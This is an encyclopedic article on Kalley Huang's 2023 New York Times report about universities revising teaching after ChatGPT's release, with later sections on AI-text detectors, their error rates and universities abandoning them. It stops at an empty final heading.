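# Kalley Huang's New York Times reporting on ChatGPT in universities and schools

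## Kalley Huang and the first weeks of ChatGPT in schools

On January 16, 2023, The New York Times published Kalley Huang's *Alarmed by A.I. Chatbots, Universities Start Revamping How They Teach* (2023), a news report on how American universities were changing their courses and exams because students had begun handing in work written by ChatGPT. OpenAI, a San Francisco company, had released the chatbot on November 30, 2022. Most of the news about it in education so far had concerned school districts that blocked it, whereas the universities mostly changed their teaching instead. The Times ran the report on its front page. Jordan News reprinted it as *Alarmed by AI chatbots, universities start revamping how they teach*, and the Irish Times carried a story with nearly the same words from one of Huang's interviewees, according to University at Buffalo's *Rise of AI sparks alarm on college campuses*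 (2023). The report was a single article, and education was never Huang's regular subject.

Huang comes from New York, studied statistics at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, and worked for the El Paso Times, The Dallas Morning News and The Texas Tribune before joining the Times, according to Roush (2023), in *The Information hires Huang as a data reporter*. At the Times she covered youth and technology from San Francisco as a technology reporting fellow, in a program the paper describes as a year of full-time work for journalists early in their careers. Her other early story on AI, from April 2023, fits the same beat. It covered the fake pictures of Pope Francis that people were making with the image generator Midjourney, especially one of him in a white puffer jacket, which drew 20.6 million views in a single tweet, according to the NZ Herald reprint. That same month The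 Information, a technology news site, hired her as a data reporter, and by August she had moved to covering Meta, Facebook's parent company, as Roush reported in *Huang moves to Meta beat for The Information* (2023). She returned to the Times in December 2025 to cover Apple. Roush (2025), in *Huang rejoins NY Times to cover Apple*, printed the memo in which the business editor, Ellen Pollock, welcomed her back. Pollock recalled three stories from the fellowship and put the universities first, writing that Huang had "memorably reported" on how they coped with ChatGPT. The other two were about TikTok as a search tool and the fashion for old digital cameras. Praise is expected in a welcome memo, but this one shows that her editors still remembered the ChatGPT story almost three years later.

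### What ChatGPT could do, and why the essay was exposed

ChatGPT is a form of generative AI, software that produces text, images or code in response to a written request. OpenAI (2022) released it as a free "research preview" and described it as a conversational program that could answer follow-up questions, correct itself and decline requests. The company started from GPT-3.5, a language model (a program that learns from a very large body of writing to produce more of it). Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked alternative replies to the same message. OpenAI used those rankings to build a second model that scored replies, and adjusted the chatbot until its replies scored better.

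This method made the chatbot wordy, because the trainers tended to prefer longer answers that looked comprehensive. OpenAI listed the wordiness among ChatGPT's faults, but it could be useful to a student who has to write five pages for homework. OpenAI also warned that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter in December that it was "a mistake to be relying on it for anything important right now."

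OpenAI had launched GPT-3, an earlier model that could write fluent paragraphs, in 2020. In the Associated Press article *Schools declare war against a new tech tool that students can use*, O'Brien (2023) explained that anyone with an internet connection could now use such a model for free by typing to it in ordinary language. O'Brien wrote that it could produce a persuasive term paper on the causes of the American Civil War within seconds.

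The assignment most at risk was the take-home essay, which students write without supervision. The teacher sees only the finished text and infers from it that the student has read something, thought about it and found words for it. ChatGPT let students submit an essay without doing any of those things. In a supervised assessment, such as an in-class essay or an oral exam, the inference is much safer because the teacher watches the student do the work.

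Before ChatGPT, students could cheat on essays by copying existing text or paying a ghostwriter. Plagiarism software could catch copying by looking for passages that match existing documents. But ChatGPT wrote a new essay each time, even from the same request, as MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is going to change education, not destroy it* pointed out a few months later. So the software had no original to match, and students no longer had to find and pay a ghostwriter. "It equalizes cheating for everyone," Helen Crompton, who teaches instructional technology at Old Dominion University in Virginia, told the magazine.

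Within weeks, physicists at Durham University in England had tested how well AI could do on a real assessment from one of the university's physics modules. The assessment has students answer five open-ended questions in 300 words each. For *The Death of the Short-Form Physics Essay in the Coming AI Revolution*, Yeadon, Inyang and colleagues (2022) had AI write fifty answers, which they combined into ten complete submissions. Five markers graded these independently. The submissions averaged 71%, give or take 2 points, which matched the module's average. A mark at that level most likely earns a First, the top class of degree in Britain. The plagiarism scores were about 2% from Grammarly and 7% from Turnitin.

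That is strong evidence about short essays in one physics course and weaker evidence about anything longer. Research papers need sources, and early ChatGPT was poor at providing them. It also could not write about current events. In *New York City Blocks ChatGPT at Schools. Should Other Districts Follow?*, Klein (2023) interviewed Mary Beth Hertz, a Philadelphia teacher, in the first days of January. Hertz noted that ChatGPT rarely included citations, and thought teachers might catch cheats more easily than they feared.

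The Durham marks do not show that students everywhere were already cheating. David Smith, a professor of bioscience education at Sheffield Hallam University, told MIT Technology Review that many of his students had not heard of ChatGPT until he brought it up. In a survey commissioned by the Walton Family Foundation in February 2023, more than half of 1,002 American schoolteachers had used ChatGPT, compared with a third of 1,000 students aged 12 to 17.

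### The network blocks of December 2022 and January 2023

School districts acted before universities did. By December 28, Meckler and Verma (2022) were describing teachers and professors as in "a near-panic" in their Washington Post article *As AI writing gets better, teachers work to stop the inevitable cheating*. The quickest measure a district could take was a network block, which makes a website unreachable only on the district's own devices and Wi-Fi.

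Los Angeles Unified, the second-largest district in the country, blocked ChatGPT in December. The district said this was to "protect academic honesty, while a risk/benefit assessment is conducted", according to Chalkbeat's *New York City schools blocked ChatGPT*. Seattle blocked the site on school devices the same month. District spokesman Tim Robinson told GeekWire that Seattle "does not allow cheating and requires original thought and work from students", and the district classed ChatGPT with other "cheating tools" that it already filtered.

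New York City, the largest district, followed at the start of January for different reasons, and officials confirmed the block on January 3. Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks* quotes a spokeswoman, Jenna Lyle, who cited "negative impacts on student learning" and worries about whether the content was safe and accurate. Lyle said the tool might give quick answers, but it "does not build critical-thinking and problem-solving skills". Schools that wanted to study the technology could ask for access. The city had added ChatGPT to a list of restricted sites that already included Netflix, Roblox and YouTube (Education Week, 2023).

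Lyle did not mention cheating in the statement, but much of the coverage gave it as the reason for the block, as did Huang in a sentence about both New York and Seattle. Whether the block made sense depends partly on the reason for it. A filter on school Wi-Fi is almost useless for stopping children from handing in essays that a chatbot wrote, since they write those essays at home. It is roughly suited to keeping an unreliable program out of lessons, though pupils can still get around it with their phones.

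Montgomery County, the largest school system in Maryland, also blocked ChatGPT as of January 3, according to WTOP's *DC region schools ban AI tool ChatGPT* (2023), and Tech Policy Press reported that Oakland, California, did too. Outside the United States, the Australian states of Queensland and New South Wales imposed bans. But when Chalkbeat listed the positions of eight other large US districts just after New York's decision, only Los Angeles and Baltimore County reported a block, and Baltimore County said that it had not changed any policy. Chicago was reviewing the chatbot, and Philadelphia had left it open. Asked separately, a spokesperson for Cobb County, Georgia, said that it could be "a valuable tool" in the hands of a good teacher.

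The blocks met objections at once. Adam Stevens, a history teacher at Brooklyn Tech, told Chalkbeat that people had said the same things about Google fifteen or twenty years earlier. He thought the threat came from schools that had trained children to chase points on a marking scheme, because a machine can write an essay that follows a formula. The experts whom Klein consulted raised more practical objections. Joseph South, of the International Society for Technology in Education, said it would take little skill to open ChatGPT on a home computer and paste the result into the school's system for handing in work. Hertz considered fairness, arguing that a school block most affects children who have no device or internet connection at home, since everyone else can still use the site in the evening. New York dropped its block in May 2023, but both New York and Los Angeles imposed new limits on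 AI in September 2026, as Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reported.

### Kevin Roose's case against bans

On January 12, four days before Huang's report, the Times published the best-known version of these objections, *Don’t Ban ChatGPT in Schools. Teach With It*, by its technology columnist Kevin Roose. Roose (2023) wrote that he had talked with dozens of educators and had "come around to the view" that bans were a mistake.

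Roose first argued that a ban would be hard to enforce. Students have their own phones and laptops, and when he asked ChatGPT how a student might get past a school's block, it gave him five plausible methods, including a VPN, a service that disguises web traffic. He wrote that programs meant to recognise AI writing were unreliable and that a student could fool them by changing a few words. A watermark hidden in ChatGPT's output would help only until rival chatbots without one arrived. Several teachers also told him that policing the chatbot sounded worse than the cheating. Roose therefore proposed that for the rest of the school year schools treat ChatGPT like a calculator, allowing it for some assignments but not others, and assume that any unsupervised student was probably using it. Over the summer, teachers could replace take-home exams with tests or discussions in class.

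Roose also argued that ChatGPT could help with teaching. Cherie Shields, who teaches English at a high school in Oregon, had her students use it to outline an essay comparing two short stories. They then put their laptops away and wrote the essay by hand. Jon Gold, a history teacher in Rhode Island, had ChatGPT write ten quiz questions about an article on Ukraine and found six of them usable. Roose's last reason, which he thought was the biggest, was that students would graduate into a world full of such programs and would need to know their strengths and weaknesses.

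These arguments vary in strength. A block cannot reach a student's phone, and New York's own officials did not claim otherwise, but this shows only that a block fails outside school. Roose's own remedy depends on supervision with "devices stashed away", which is a stricter, more local ban. The case for ChatGPT as a teaching aid rested on teachers' impressions after a few weeks of use, and nobody had yet measured whether their students learned more. The argument about preparing students for the future was right that the technology would keep improving, and OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, that March. It is less clear that an eleven-year-old needs practice with today's chatbot to use a quite different one as an adult. Roose conceded that teachers' fears were reasonable, and admitted that writing the column had made him "a little sad", since he had loved school and its essays.

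Roose's piece is a signed column, written in the first person. His verdict, given in the line under his headline, is that the tool's educational potential "outweighs its risks". Huang wrote a news report. She interviewed more than 30 professors, students and administrators, according to the note beneath her byline, and she never recommends that a university ban ChatGPT or welcome it. The judgments in her article belong to the people she quotes. Some of her wording is colourful, such as "eerily articulate" for the chatbot's prose, and the headline calls the universities "alarmed", but neither amounts to a position on what they should do.

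Roose and Huang both say that students can easily get around a school's block, but they use this fact differently. Roose concludes from it that schools should stop blocking ChatGPT, while Huang mentions it in half a sentence, as background, before moving on to the universities. Roose was also writing mainly about schools for children, and he suggested that teachers switch over the summer from take-home exams to work in class. Huang found professors already making that change for the term that had just begun.

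## The article of January 16, 2023, and its sources

Huang's article opens with an essay submitted to Antony Aumann, a professor of philosophy at Northern Michigan University. Aumann was grading papers for his world religions course in December 2022 when he read what he called "the best paper in the class." It discussed the morality of burqa bans in clean paragraphs, with fitting examples and rigorous arguments. Aumann thought it suspiciously good and asked the student about it. The student confessed that ChatGPT had written it.

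Aumann drew up new rules for the semester that was just starting. Students would write their first drafts in the classroom, using browsers that monitor and restrict computer activity, and would have to explain each revision in later drafts. He also planned to have students evaluate ChatGPT's answers, so that class discussions would include the views of "this alien robot" as well as those of the people in the room. He might drop essays in later semesters.

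*Teaching and Learning in the Era of ChatGPT* (2023), a lesson plan built on the article, asks pupils why the writer started with an anecdote. One likely reason is that it tells a complete story in a few short paragraphs, from suspicion to confession to a new policy. But the confession also makes it an easy case, and Huang did not address the much harder problem a teacher faces when a student denies everything.

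### The responses, in the order Huang gave them

Huang then wrote that universities in general were reluctant to ban ChatGPT because administrators doubted that a ban would work and did not want to infringe on academic freedom, which includes a professor's freedom to decide how to teach. Joe Glover, the provost (chief academic officer) of the University of Florida, told her that his university tried to set general policies that support teachers' authority over their classes, instead of targeting specific methods of cheating. He expected more innovations to follow ChatGPT. Glover's comments support the point about academic freedom, but the article offers only Huang's summary of administrators' doubts about whether a ban would work.

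Aumann similarly told Futurism, a technology news site, soon after the article appeared that administrators wanted to let each teacher respond in their own way. He called the patchwork of policies this would produce across classes and departments "just life in academia."

The largest change Huang described was in assessment. Professors at George Washington University, Rutgers University and Appalachian State University were phasing out take-home, open-book assignments, which had become a dominant form of assessment during the pandemic. They were choosing in-class assignments, handwritten papers, oral exams and group work instead. Group work fits this list poorly, because a group that meets without the teacher present can use a chatbot as easily as one student can.

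Huang quoted nobody from these three universities, but Christopher Bartel, a philosopher at Appalachian State, spoke to Business Insider that week. In *College professors are considering creative ways to stop students from using AI* (2023), he said he was "going medieval on the students" with oral exams. He also worried about students with deep anxieties about speaking in public, a problem Huang's article does not mention.

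Other professors still assigned essays but were changing the questions. Sid Dobrin, who chaired the English department at the University of Florida, told Huang that students were "plagiarizing this because the assignments can be plagiarized." Some teachers now asked students to write about their own lives or current events. Frederick Luis Aldama, the humanities chair at the University of Texas at Austin, intended to assign recent or obscure works that ChatGPT was less likely to know well, for example by replacing *A Midsummer Night's Dream* with Shakespeare's early sonnets. A novel published the previous month would have been a better example, since the sonnets are four centuries old, free to read online and widely written about.

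Questions about current events did target a real weakness, because the free ChatGPT could not search the web and its training data stopped at the end of 2021. Stairs (2023) noted in *The Philosopher, the Bot, the Student, His Essay* that by June OpenAI had begun to narrow this gap by giving the program access to the internet.

Aldama and others also planned to grade more strictly. A thesis, an introduction, supporting paragraphs and a conclusion would no longer be enough. Aldama wanted B-range papers to show some of the imagination that teachers had expected of an A. This would lower the grades of formulaic chatbot essays, but also of competent, ordinary essays that students wrote without help.

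The University at Buffalo and Furman University, in South Carolina, planned to discuss AI in required courses that teach new students about ideas such as academic integrity. Kelly Ahuna, who directs Buffalo's academic integrity office, wanted to give students a concrete example and said the aim was to prevent misconduct rather than catch it. Washington University in St. Louis and the University of Vermont were drafting academic integrity policies that would include generative AI in their definitions of plagiarism.

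John Dyer, a vice president at Dallas Theological Seminary, gave Huang the only wording of a rule. His seminary's honor code would forbid "using text written by a generation system as one's own". The clause plainly covers Aumann's student, but it is less clear how it applies to a student who asks ChatGPT for ideas, or for comments on a draft, and then does the writing alone.

Some professors and universities also planned to use AI detectors, programs that estimate whether AI wrote a text. Turnitin, the plagiarism detection company, said that during 2023 it would add more features for identifying AI writing. Edward Tian, a Princeton senior who had created a detector called GPTZero, told Huang that more than 6,000 teachers had signed up for it, including some at Harvard, Yale and the University of Rhode Island. An OpenAI spokeswoman, whom Huang did not name, said the company was also working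 on a way to identify ChatGPT's text.

The article covered students last. Lizzie Shackney, 27, a student at the University of Pennsylvania's law and design schools, used ChatGPT to brainstorm for papers and debug code. She thought that in some disciplines you were not supposed to "spin your wheels", and that her effort was better spent on understanding what the code meant. But ChatGPT sometimes explained ideas wrongly or misquoted sources. Penn also had no rules on it, and she did not want to depend on something the university might later ban or treat as cheating.

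Huang contrasted her with students who boasted on Reddit about handing in work done by ChatGPT, and with a student who pasted a multiple-choice exam into the chatbot in a TikTok video.

### Who speaks in the article

Huang interviewed more than 30 people and attributes statements to eight of them by name. Aumann, Dobrin and Aldama are professors, and two of them also run departments. Glover, Ahuna and Dyer are administrators. Tian is a student but speaks as the maker of a product. Shackney is the only person who describes using ChatGPT for coursework. The student who submitted the burqa essay appears only in Aumann's account.

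Huang could not quote 30 people in about 1,400 words, and she presumably drew on the others for phrases such as "some professors". Still, her selection affects what readers learn. All three professors she quotes work in the humanities, where the essay matters most. She quotes no science teacher, although Shackney's main example is programming. Nobody describes the extra work of running oral exams or reading handwritten papers. Huang also includes nobody who had been wrongly accused of using AI, and she does not mention that detectors can mistake human writing for a machine's.

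The article cites no study of how many students were cheating or what students were learning. Little research existed seven weeks after ChatGPT's release, though the Durham physicists had already published their test of AI-written essays. Huang's evidence of cheating came from Aumann's case and social media. She reported that the hashtag #chatgpt had more than 578 million views on TikTok, but people use that hashtag for anything to do with ChatGPT, so the figure indicates the program's fame rather than how many students were handing in its work.

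The Times printed letters in reply to the article, and Tony reposted them on a City University of New York blog. Elizabeth Gallori, a high school senior in Massachusetts, wrote that she had learned more from essays than from any exam because they gave her time to probe her own thinking. Removing writing from courses, or forcing students to write very quickly, would cheat her of that, she wrote. Walt Gardner, who had taught English for 28 years, suggested collecting a short in-class essay before teaching began and comparing later work with it.

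### How Aumann's case became news

Aumann told the longer version of his story on March 1, 2023, in KJK Student Defense's *Using ChatGPT*, a podcast by two lawyers who represent students accused of misconduct. A friend of his had also caught a student, and the friend's Facebook post about it went viral. When people went looking for others with a similar story, "they liked my story," Aumann said.

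He did not name the friend, who was probably Darren Hick, a philosopher at Furman. In mid-December, Hick had caught a student cheating on an essay about David Hume and the paradox of horror (why people enjoy frightening fiction), and Stairs reports that Hick's Facebook post about it went viral. If reporters were looking for professors who had caught someone, finding one is very weak evidence of how common the cheating was.

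In Business Insider's *Two professors who say they caught students cheating on essays with ChatGPT* (2023), Aumann said that he had also caught a second student, that both students confessed, and that he had them rewrite their essays from scratch. He told Futurism that he fails only repeat offenders, because students learn the material only by completing the assignment.

### The 99.9 percent answer

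Huang left out that Aumann, after becoming suspicious and before the student confessed, had pasted the essay into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written it. He told KJK Student Defense that ChatGPT replied there was a 99.9% chance that it had, though Business Insider gives the figure as 99%. He emailed this to the student and asked for a response. He told the story again in May on the television show *Dr. Phil*, where the studio audience laughed at the idea of ChatGPT informing on itself, according to Evans in *Aumann Appears on 'Dr. Phil' Show*.

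The answer was worthless as evidence. ChatGPT generated a plausible reply, as it does with any message, and the figure of 99.9% was part of that reply. It could not search its conversations with other users for the essay, and it did not calculate a probability by measuring anything about the text. OpenAI now warns teachers in *How can educators respond to students presenting AI-generated content as their own?* that ChatGPT's responses to such questions "are random and have no basis in fact."

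A "yes" from ChatGPT is evidence that it wrote an essay only if it answers "yes" more often for essays it wrote than for essays people wrote. If a teacher thinks a student and ChatGPT are equally likely to have written an essay, and ChatGPT would answer "yes" for 95% of its own essays and 95% of students' essays, then after a "yes" the chance that ChatGPT wrote the essay is still one in two. Aumann could have checked for this by pasting in essays he knew people had written, such as his students' work from before November 2022, but he does not mention doing so.

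A case in Texas a few months later came close to providing that check. According to NBC 5, a Dallas television station, Jared Mumm, who taught an agriculture class at Texas A&M University-Commerce, ran each of his students' final assignments through ChatGPT twice, and the results identified all of them as ChatGPT's work. The university later stated that it had exonerated several of the students, while one had admitted using ChatGPT and several others had chosen to do a new assignment. The result was correct for the student who admitted using ChatGPT, but only because every student's work got the same result.

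Newer models have the same weakness. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten of them, including GPT-5, write 100 texts each, then asked every model whether it had written each of the 1,000 texts. A model that always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time. The ten models averaged 82.1% accuracy on texts of about 100 words and 72.3% on texts of about 500 words, although the longer texts contained more clues. GPT-5 almost never answered "yes", while the Chinese model GLM-4.5 did so for nearly half the texts, though it had written only a tenth. The answers therefore depended largely on each model's general tendency to answer "yes" or "no". Because all the texts came from AI, the experiment cannot show how often a chatbot would claim a student's essay as its own, but it gives no reason to trust such a claim.

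The confession is different because the student knew who had written the essay. Admitting to cheating is embarrassing and risks a penalty, so an innocent student would rarely do it. A frightened one might still accept a rewrite to end an argument with a professor who claims 99.9% certainty, but nothing in Aumann's account suggests that this happened. The chatbot's answer may even have helped persuade the student to admit the truth, as a bluff can.

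A detector had rated an essay by Hick's student 99% likely to be AI-written, but Hick told Business Insider that without a confession everything else looked like "circumstantial evidence". Stairs reports that Hick had also given ChatGPT a question on the essay's topic and got several answers that resembled the essay. This test at least compared the essay with text ChatGPT had produced. Aumann, by contrast, thought the chatbot's analysis would be good enough proof for disciplinary action.

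### Aumann's doubts, and the plan he gave up

Aumann was much more sceptical of AI detectors. He told KJK Student Defense that they labelled many human-written texts as AI-written and missed many that were AI-written. Like Roose, he thought they were easy to fool, and said that a few grammar and spelling mistakes were enough. He told Futurism that he expected detectors to improve, but probably not fast enough to keep up with the chatbots. His own ability to spot suspicious essays might not last either. After some experimenting, he had got ChatGPT to write less formally, and he told Business Insider that any red flags were "just temporary".

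One of the podcast's hosts proposed having students write essays by hand in class. Aumann objected that few of his students could write neatly and quickly by hand for long, because nobody had trained them to. His more important objection was that timed writing exercises a journalist's speed, whereas real writing means searching for the right word and revising repeatedly. Gallori had made much the same complaint from a student's perspective.

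The plan he had described to Huang, to have students write most of their essays in the classroom, partly met these objections, since students would type their first drafts and revise them later. He had still abandoned it by June 2023, according to *How education is adapting to ChatGPT* (2023), a page from the Detroit public radio station WDET. On *Dr. Phil* he explained that his class had voted on a policy, and that a surprising number of students wanted no restrictions, which he called the "Wild Wild West". He added that he had no good way to police a ban, Evans reports.

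Huang had reported that Aumann's students would write monitored drafts that semester, but he let them use ChatGPT as much as they liked. He polled them anonymously at the end. Only 20% had used it, he said in Northern Michigan University's *NMU Responds Proactively to AI*, and most of those had used it just to help with their final drafts. He concluded that some of the panic was "overblown". The poll relied on self-reports from one professor's students, and he did not say how many answered, but it is still better evidence about his classes than the single essay that brought them attention.

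His worry had shifted from catching cheats to teaching. He told WDET that universities had long taught students to think by teaching them to write, and that they had to reconsider how to teach critical thinking now that ChatGPT was doing much of the writing.

### Claims that later events could test

The term had barely begun, and Huang reported mostly what professors "planned" to do and what universities were "drafting". Her article still contains five claims that someone could check later, though the people she interviewed expressed some of them only as hopes.

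Her main claim was that universities would change how they teach instead of banning ChatGPT. The absence of university-wide bans would not be enough to confirm this, because under a policy like Glover's, most professors could forbid the tool in their own courses and keep teaching much as before.

Huang also reported that supervised assessment was replacing take-home assignments. The best test of this claim would compare how much of a student's grade came from each kind of work before and after 2023. Aumann's reversal counts against the claim, but he is one professor, and later evidence is needed to show what happened to the new exams elsewhere.

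The idea that cleverer questions and less familiar texts would be too hard for chatbots was the most fragile of the five, because it depended on the software's limits at the time. Huang wrote that some professors only hoped the approach would work, and that OpenAI would soon release GPT-4.

Anyone can read the academic integrity policies and first-year course materials to check whether they came to cover AI. It is harder to establish whether students followed the rules or could even tell what the rules allowed. Shackney was cautious because she had no rule to follow.

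Finally, professors expected detectors to find some of the cheating that the other measures had failed to prevent. Huang did not report how many AI-written essays GPTZero or Turnitin catches or how many honest ones it flags, and both figures are needed to check that expectation.

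## Detecting and measuring cheating since January 2023

OpenAI published accuracy figures for its own detector on January 31, 2023, fifteen days after Huang reported that the company was working on one. On a "challenge set" of English texts, the program identified 26% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones, according to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). At that rate, a teacher who ran it on equally difficult essays from 33 honest students could expect about three false positives. Jan Leike, the head of OpenAI's alignment team, conceded that "it will be wrong sometimes", Fortune (2023) reported. OpenAI withdrew the tool on July 20, citing its "low rate of accuracy".

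### How AI detectors work

Chatbots build text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, which leaves statistical traces. One kind of detector uses a language model to measure how predictable each word of an essay is from the words before it. AI text tends to be more predictable than human text, and its predictability varies less from sentence to sentence. GPTZero started out with measures like these. But some people also write predictably, especially in a second language in which they have a smaller vocabulary.

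OpenAI's tool was a classifier, a language model trained to tell human writing from AI writing using pairs of texts on the same topic, one of each kind. A classifier gives each text a score, and its maker sets the threshold for flagging a text as AI-written. A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer honest students but misses more AI text. OpenAI warned that its classifier could be extremely confident and wrong about writing unlike its training examples, and that it was very unreliable on texts shorter than 1,000 characters.

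A chatbot's maker can add a watermark by making the chatbot slightly favour certain words according to a secret pattern. A program given the pattern then checks whether those words appear more often than they would by chance. This could be much more accurate, but Roose noted that it would not help with text from rival chatbots that have no watermark. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that OpenAI has not released such a tool because, it says, it is wary of stigmatising people who use AI to improve their writing, such as non-native English speakers.

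All these methods add up small clues from many words. A student who replaces some words and breaks up some sentences removes part of the evidence, and the score can fall below the threshold even though the chatbot supplied the whole argument. Programs called humanizers make such changes automatically.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI detectors, GPTZero and the newer Pangram, on 642 research paper abstracts from four fields and on versions rewritten by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. When Gemini wrote a new abstract from the article, Pangram missed fewer than 3% and GPTZero about 15%. After a humanizer, a tool that rewords AI text to avoid detection, had reworked all the AI versions, both detectors missed more than 96% of them.

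The researchers also had the AI polish abstracts that people had written. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones, and GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. A student who asks a chatbot to improve an essay may therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who has it write the essay and then uses a humanizer. The experiment probably exaggerates the risk from a simple grammar check, since the researchers told the AI to rewrite each abstract with at least some changes. It also tested published abstracts rather than student essays.

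### Turnitin, GPTZero and the honest student

Universities were widely using Turnitin's detector within months of Huang's article. By July 2023 they had run 65 million essays through it in three months, according to Times Higher Education. Vanderbilt University, in Tennessee, disabled it that August. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) recounts an estimate by the university that the tool could have wrongly labelled around 750 of the 75,000 papers Vanderbilt students submitted in 2022. The estimate applies a 1% error rate to the number of papers and is not a count of actual mistakes.

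The best-known evidence that detectors are unfair comes from a 2023 study that ran 91 essays by non-native English speakers through seven detectors. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-generated. Critics still cite this figure, including Goldbach, who spent a decade building plagiarism software, in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (2026). The study is good evidence that early detectors were biased against these writers, but its sample was small and the products have since changed, so it cannot establish the error rate of a detector in 2026.

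In the spring of 2025 there was a public dispute over Turnitin at Buffalo, where Kelly Ahuna had told Huang that the aim was to prevent misconduct rather than catch it. Kelsey Auman, a student in the university's School of Public Health, learned in April that Turnitin had scored three of her assignments, dating back to February, at 60%, 67% and 97% AI. The score estimates how much of the text AI wrote, not how likely the student is to have cheated. Auman told Buckley, in *‘Why would I cheat’*, that she never used AI for schoolwork, and asked, "how do you prove a negative". She showed her professor screenshots of her browser history from her research, persuaded the university that she had not cheated, and graduated in May.

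Her petition, *Disable Turnitin AI Detection at UB*, drew 1,366 signatures. It alleges that professors had flagged up to half a class at a time, and that the university's only guidance to them was to start the academic integrity process at a score of 35 to 45%. The university told Buckley that it never relied solely on a detector and that instructors needed additional evidence. Both accounts could be true, because a score can start a case even if deciding it requires more evidence, and the student then has to prepare a defence.

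According to a summary reposted by mrgiorgi (2025), the Times reported in May 2025, in *A New Headache for Honest Students*, that some students were recording their screens for hours while they did homework. They wanted evidence ready in case they were accused of cheating. One student at the University of Houston-Downtown got her grade back after sending the English department's chair a 15-page PDF of time-stamped screenshots.

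### The accuracy tests of 2026

The newest detectors wrongly flag human writing far less often than OpenAI's did. Karr and colleagues found that neither GPTZero nor Pangram flagged any original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before chatbots could have written them. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) likewise reports very low false-positive rates for both detectors on application essays submitted before ChatGPT's release. GPTZero's false-positive rate rose by an order of magnitude when the researchers also counted essays it labelled "mixed" and accepted less confident results. What a university counts as a flag can therefore matter as much as which detector it uses.

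The drawback is that more AI text gets through. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, or 0.02%, but missed between 26.5% and 45.2% of AI-rewritten abstracts, depending on the field. Its success also depended strongly on which version of a model was used, so a detector can become less accurate when a new chatbot comes out.

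These studies did not test Turnitin, and they do not settle whether detectors are reliable for non-native writers. In *AI Is Killing Higher Ed. Here's How to Save It* (2026), the philosopher Victor Kumar argues that Pangram is reliable for them too, but the evidence he links to comes from the company.

General-purpose AI models have also become good detectors. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports near-zero false-positive rates on 9,687 human-written English documents, and one of the models costs $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram. These results don't justify Aumann's query to ChatGPT, because he used a much weaker model and asked it whether it had written the text itself. Some cheap models are still poor detectors. Karr and colleagues also tried a detector based on the small model GPT-5 Nano, and it flagged 46.7% of the abstracts from before ChatGPT.

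### What a flag is worth

Even an accurate detector can produce many false accusations if few students cheat. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 essays, 100 are written by AI. A detector that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag 80 AI essays and 18 honest ones, and miss 20 AI essays. Nearly one in five flagged essays would be an honest student's work.

If *p* is the share of essays that AI wrote, *t* the share of those the detector catches, and *f* its false-positive rate, the chance a flag is right is *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*). In the example, this is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.018), or about 82%. If AI had written only 20 of the essays, the same detector would catch 16 and wrongly flag about 20, so most of the accused students would be innocent.

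Mount Royal University's *Advisory* cites a calculation by Bassett and colleagues, who assume that a detector catches 90% of AI-written papers and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. The chance that a flagged paper is AI-written then ranges from below 50% to above 95%, depending on how many students use AI, which a university does not know.

The risk of a false flag also grows with each essay a student submits. At a 2% false-positive rate, an honest student who submits 30 essays would have about a 45% chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent. They probably are not, since a detector that wrongly flags a student's writing once is likely to do so again. The false flags would then fall on fewer students, each of whom would get several.

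This objection is much weaker if the false-positive rate is as low as the recent tests suggest. Kumar calculates that if AI wrote 5% of essays and Pangram wrongly flagged one honest essay in 10,000, about one flag in 500 would be wrong. If it wrongly flagged ten times as many honest essays, about one flag in 50 would be wrong. He proposes that a first flag should only require the student to redo the assignment, so that an innocent student would lose only time.

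That is a reasonable case for using a good detector, but only to determine whether AI produced the wording. A detector can correctly flag an essay that a student wrote and a chatbot polished, but the flag does not show that the student broke a rule.

### Universities that dropped detectors, and some that did not

Washington State University (not Washington University in St. Louis) cancelled Turnitin's AI detection in February 2026. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (2026), vice provost Bill Davis explained that instructors had run 148,547 assessments through it in the fall of 2024, so even a 1% false-positive rate would mean about 1,485 wrong flags. That slightly overstates the number, because AI-written work cannot produce a false positive. Davis also reported that a third of the AI cases before the university's hearing boards between 2023 and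 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser's only evidence was a detector's result. Those findings reflect a lack of proof and don't necessarily mean the students were innocent.

Davis named six other research universities that had banned Turnitin's detector in integrity cases, including Berkeley, Michigan State and the University of Washington. According to Token Runner, Yale's teaching centre does not endorse AI detectors and leaves Turnitin's switched off, although Edward Tian told Huang that teachers at Yale and two other universities had signed up for GPTZero. Mashabane (2026), in *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools*, found that some South African universities have stopped using detectors and one never started.

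Some universities are breaking with Turnitin for reasons other than accuracy. *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts* (Luckhurst, 2026) reported that Newcastle and Southampton are leaving the company altogether over licence terms that might let it use student work for AI purposes. Turnitin replied that it trains a classifier to identify AI text but does not train generative AI. University College London is phasing out one Turnitin product over the same terms, according to Times Higher Education's *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026). The University of Westminster gave reasons closer to Huang's subject, saying that Turnitin's plagiarism checker was "largely ineffective" against generative AI and that the company's AI detectors carried a recognised risk of false positives.

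A few universities have moved the other way. Kumar reports that Dartmouth now authorises professors to use Pangram, and that the University of Chicago accepts its results as evidence in disciplinary hearings.

### Whether cheating rose

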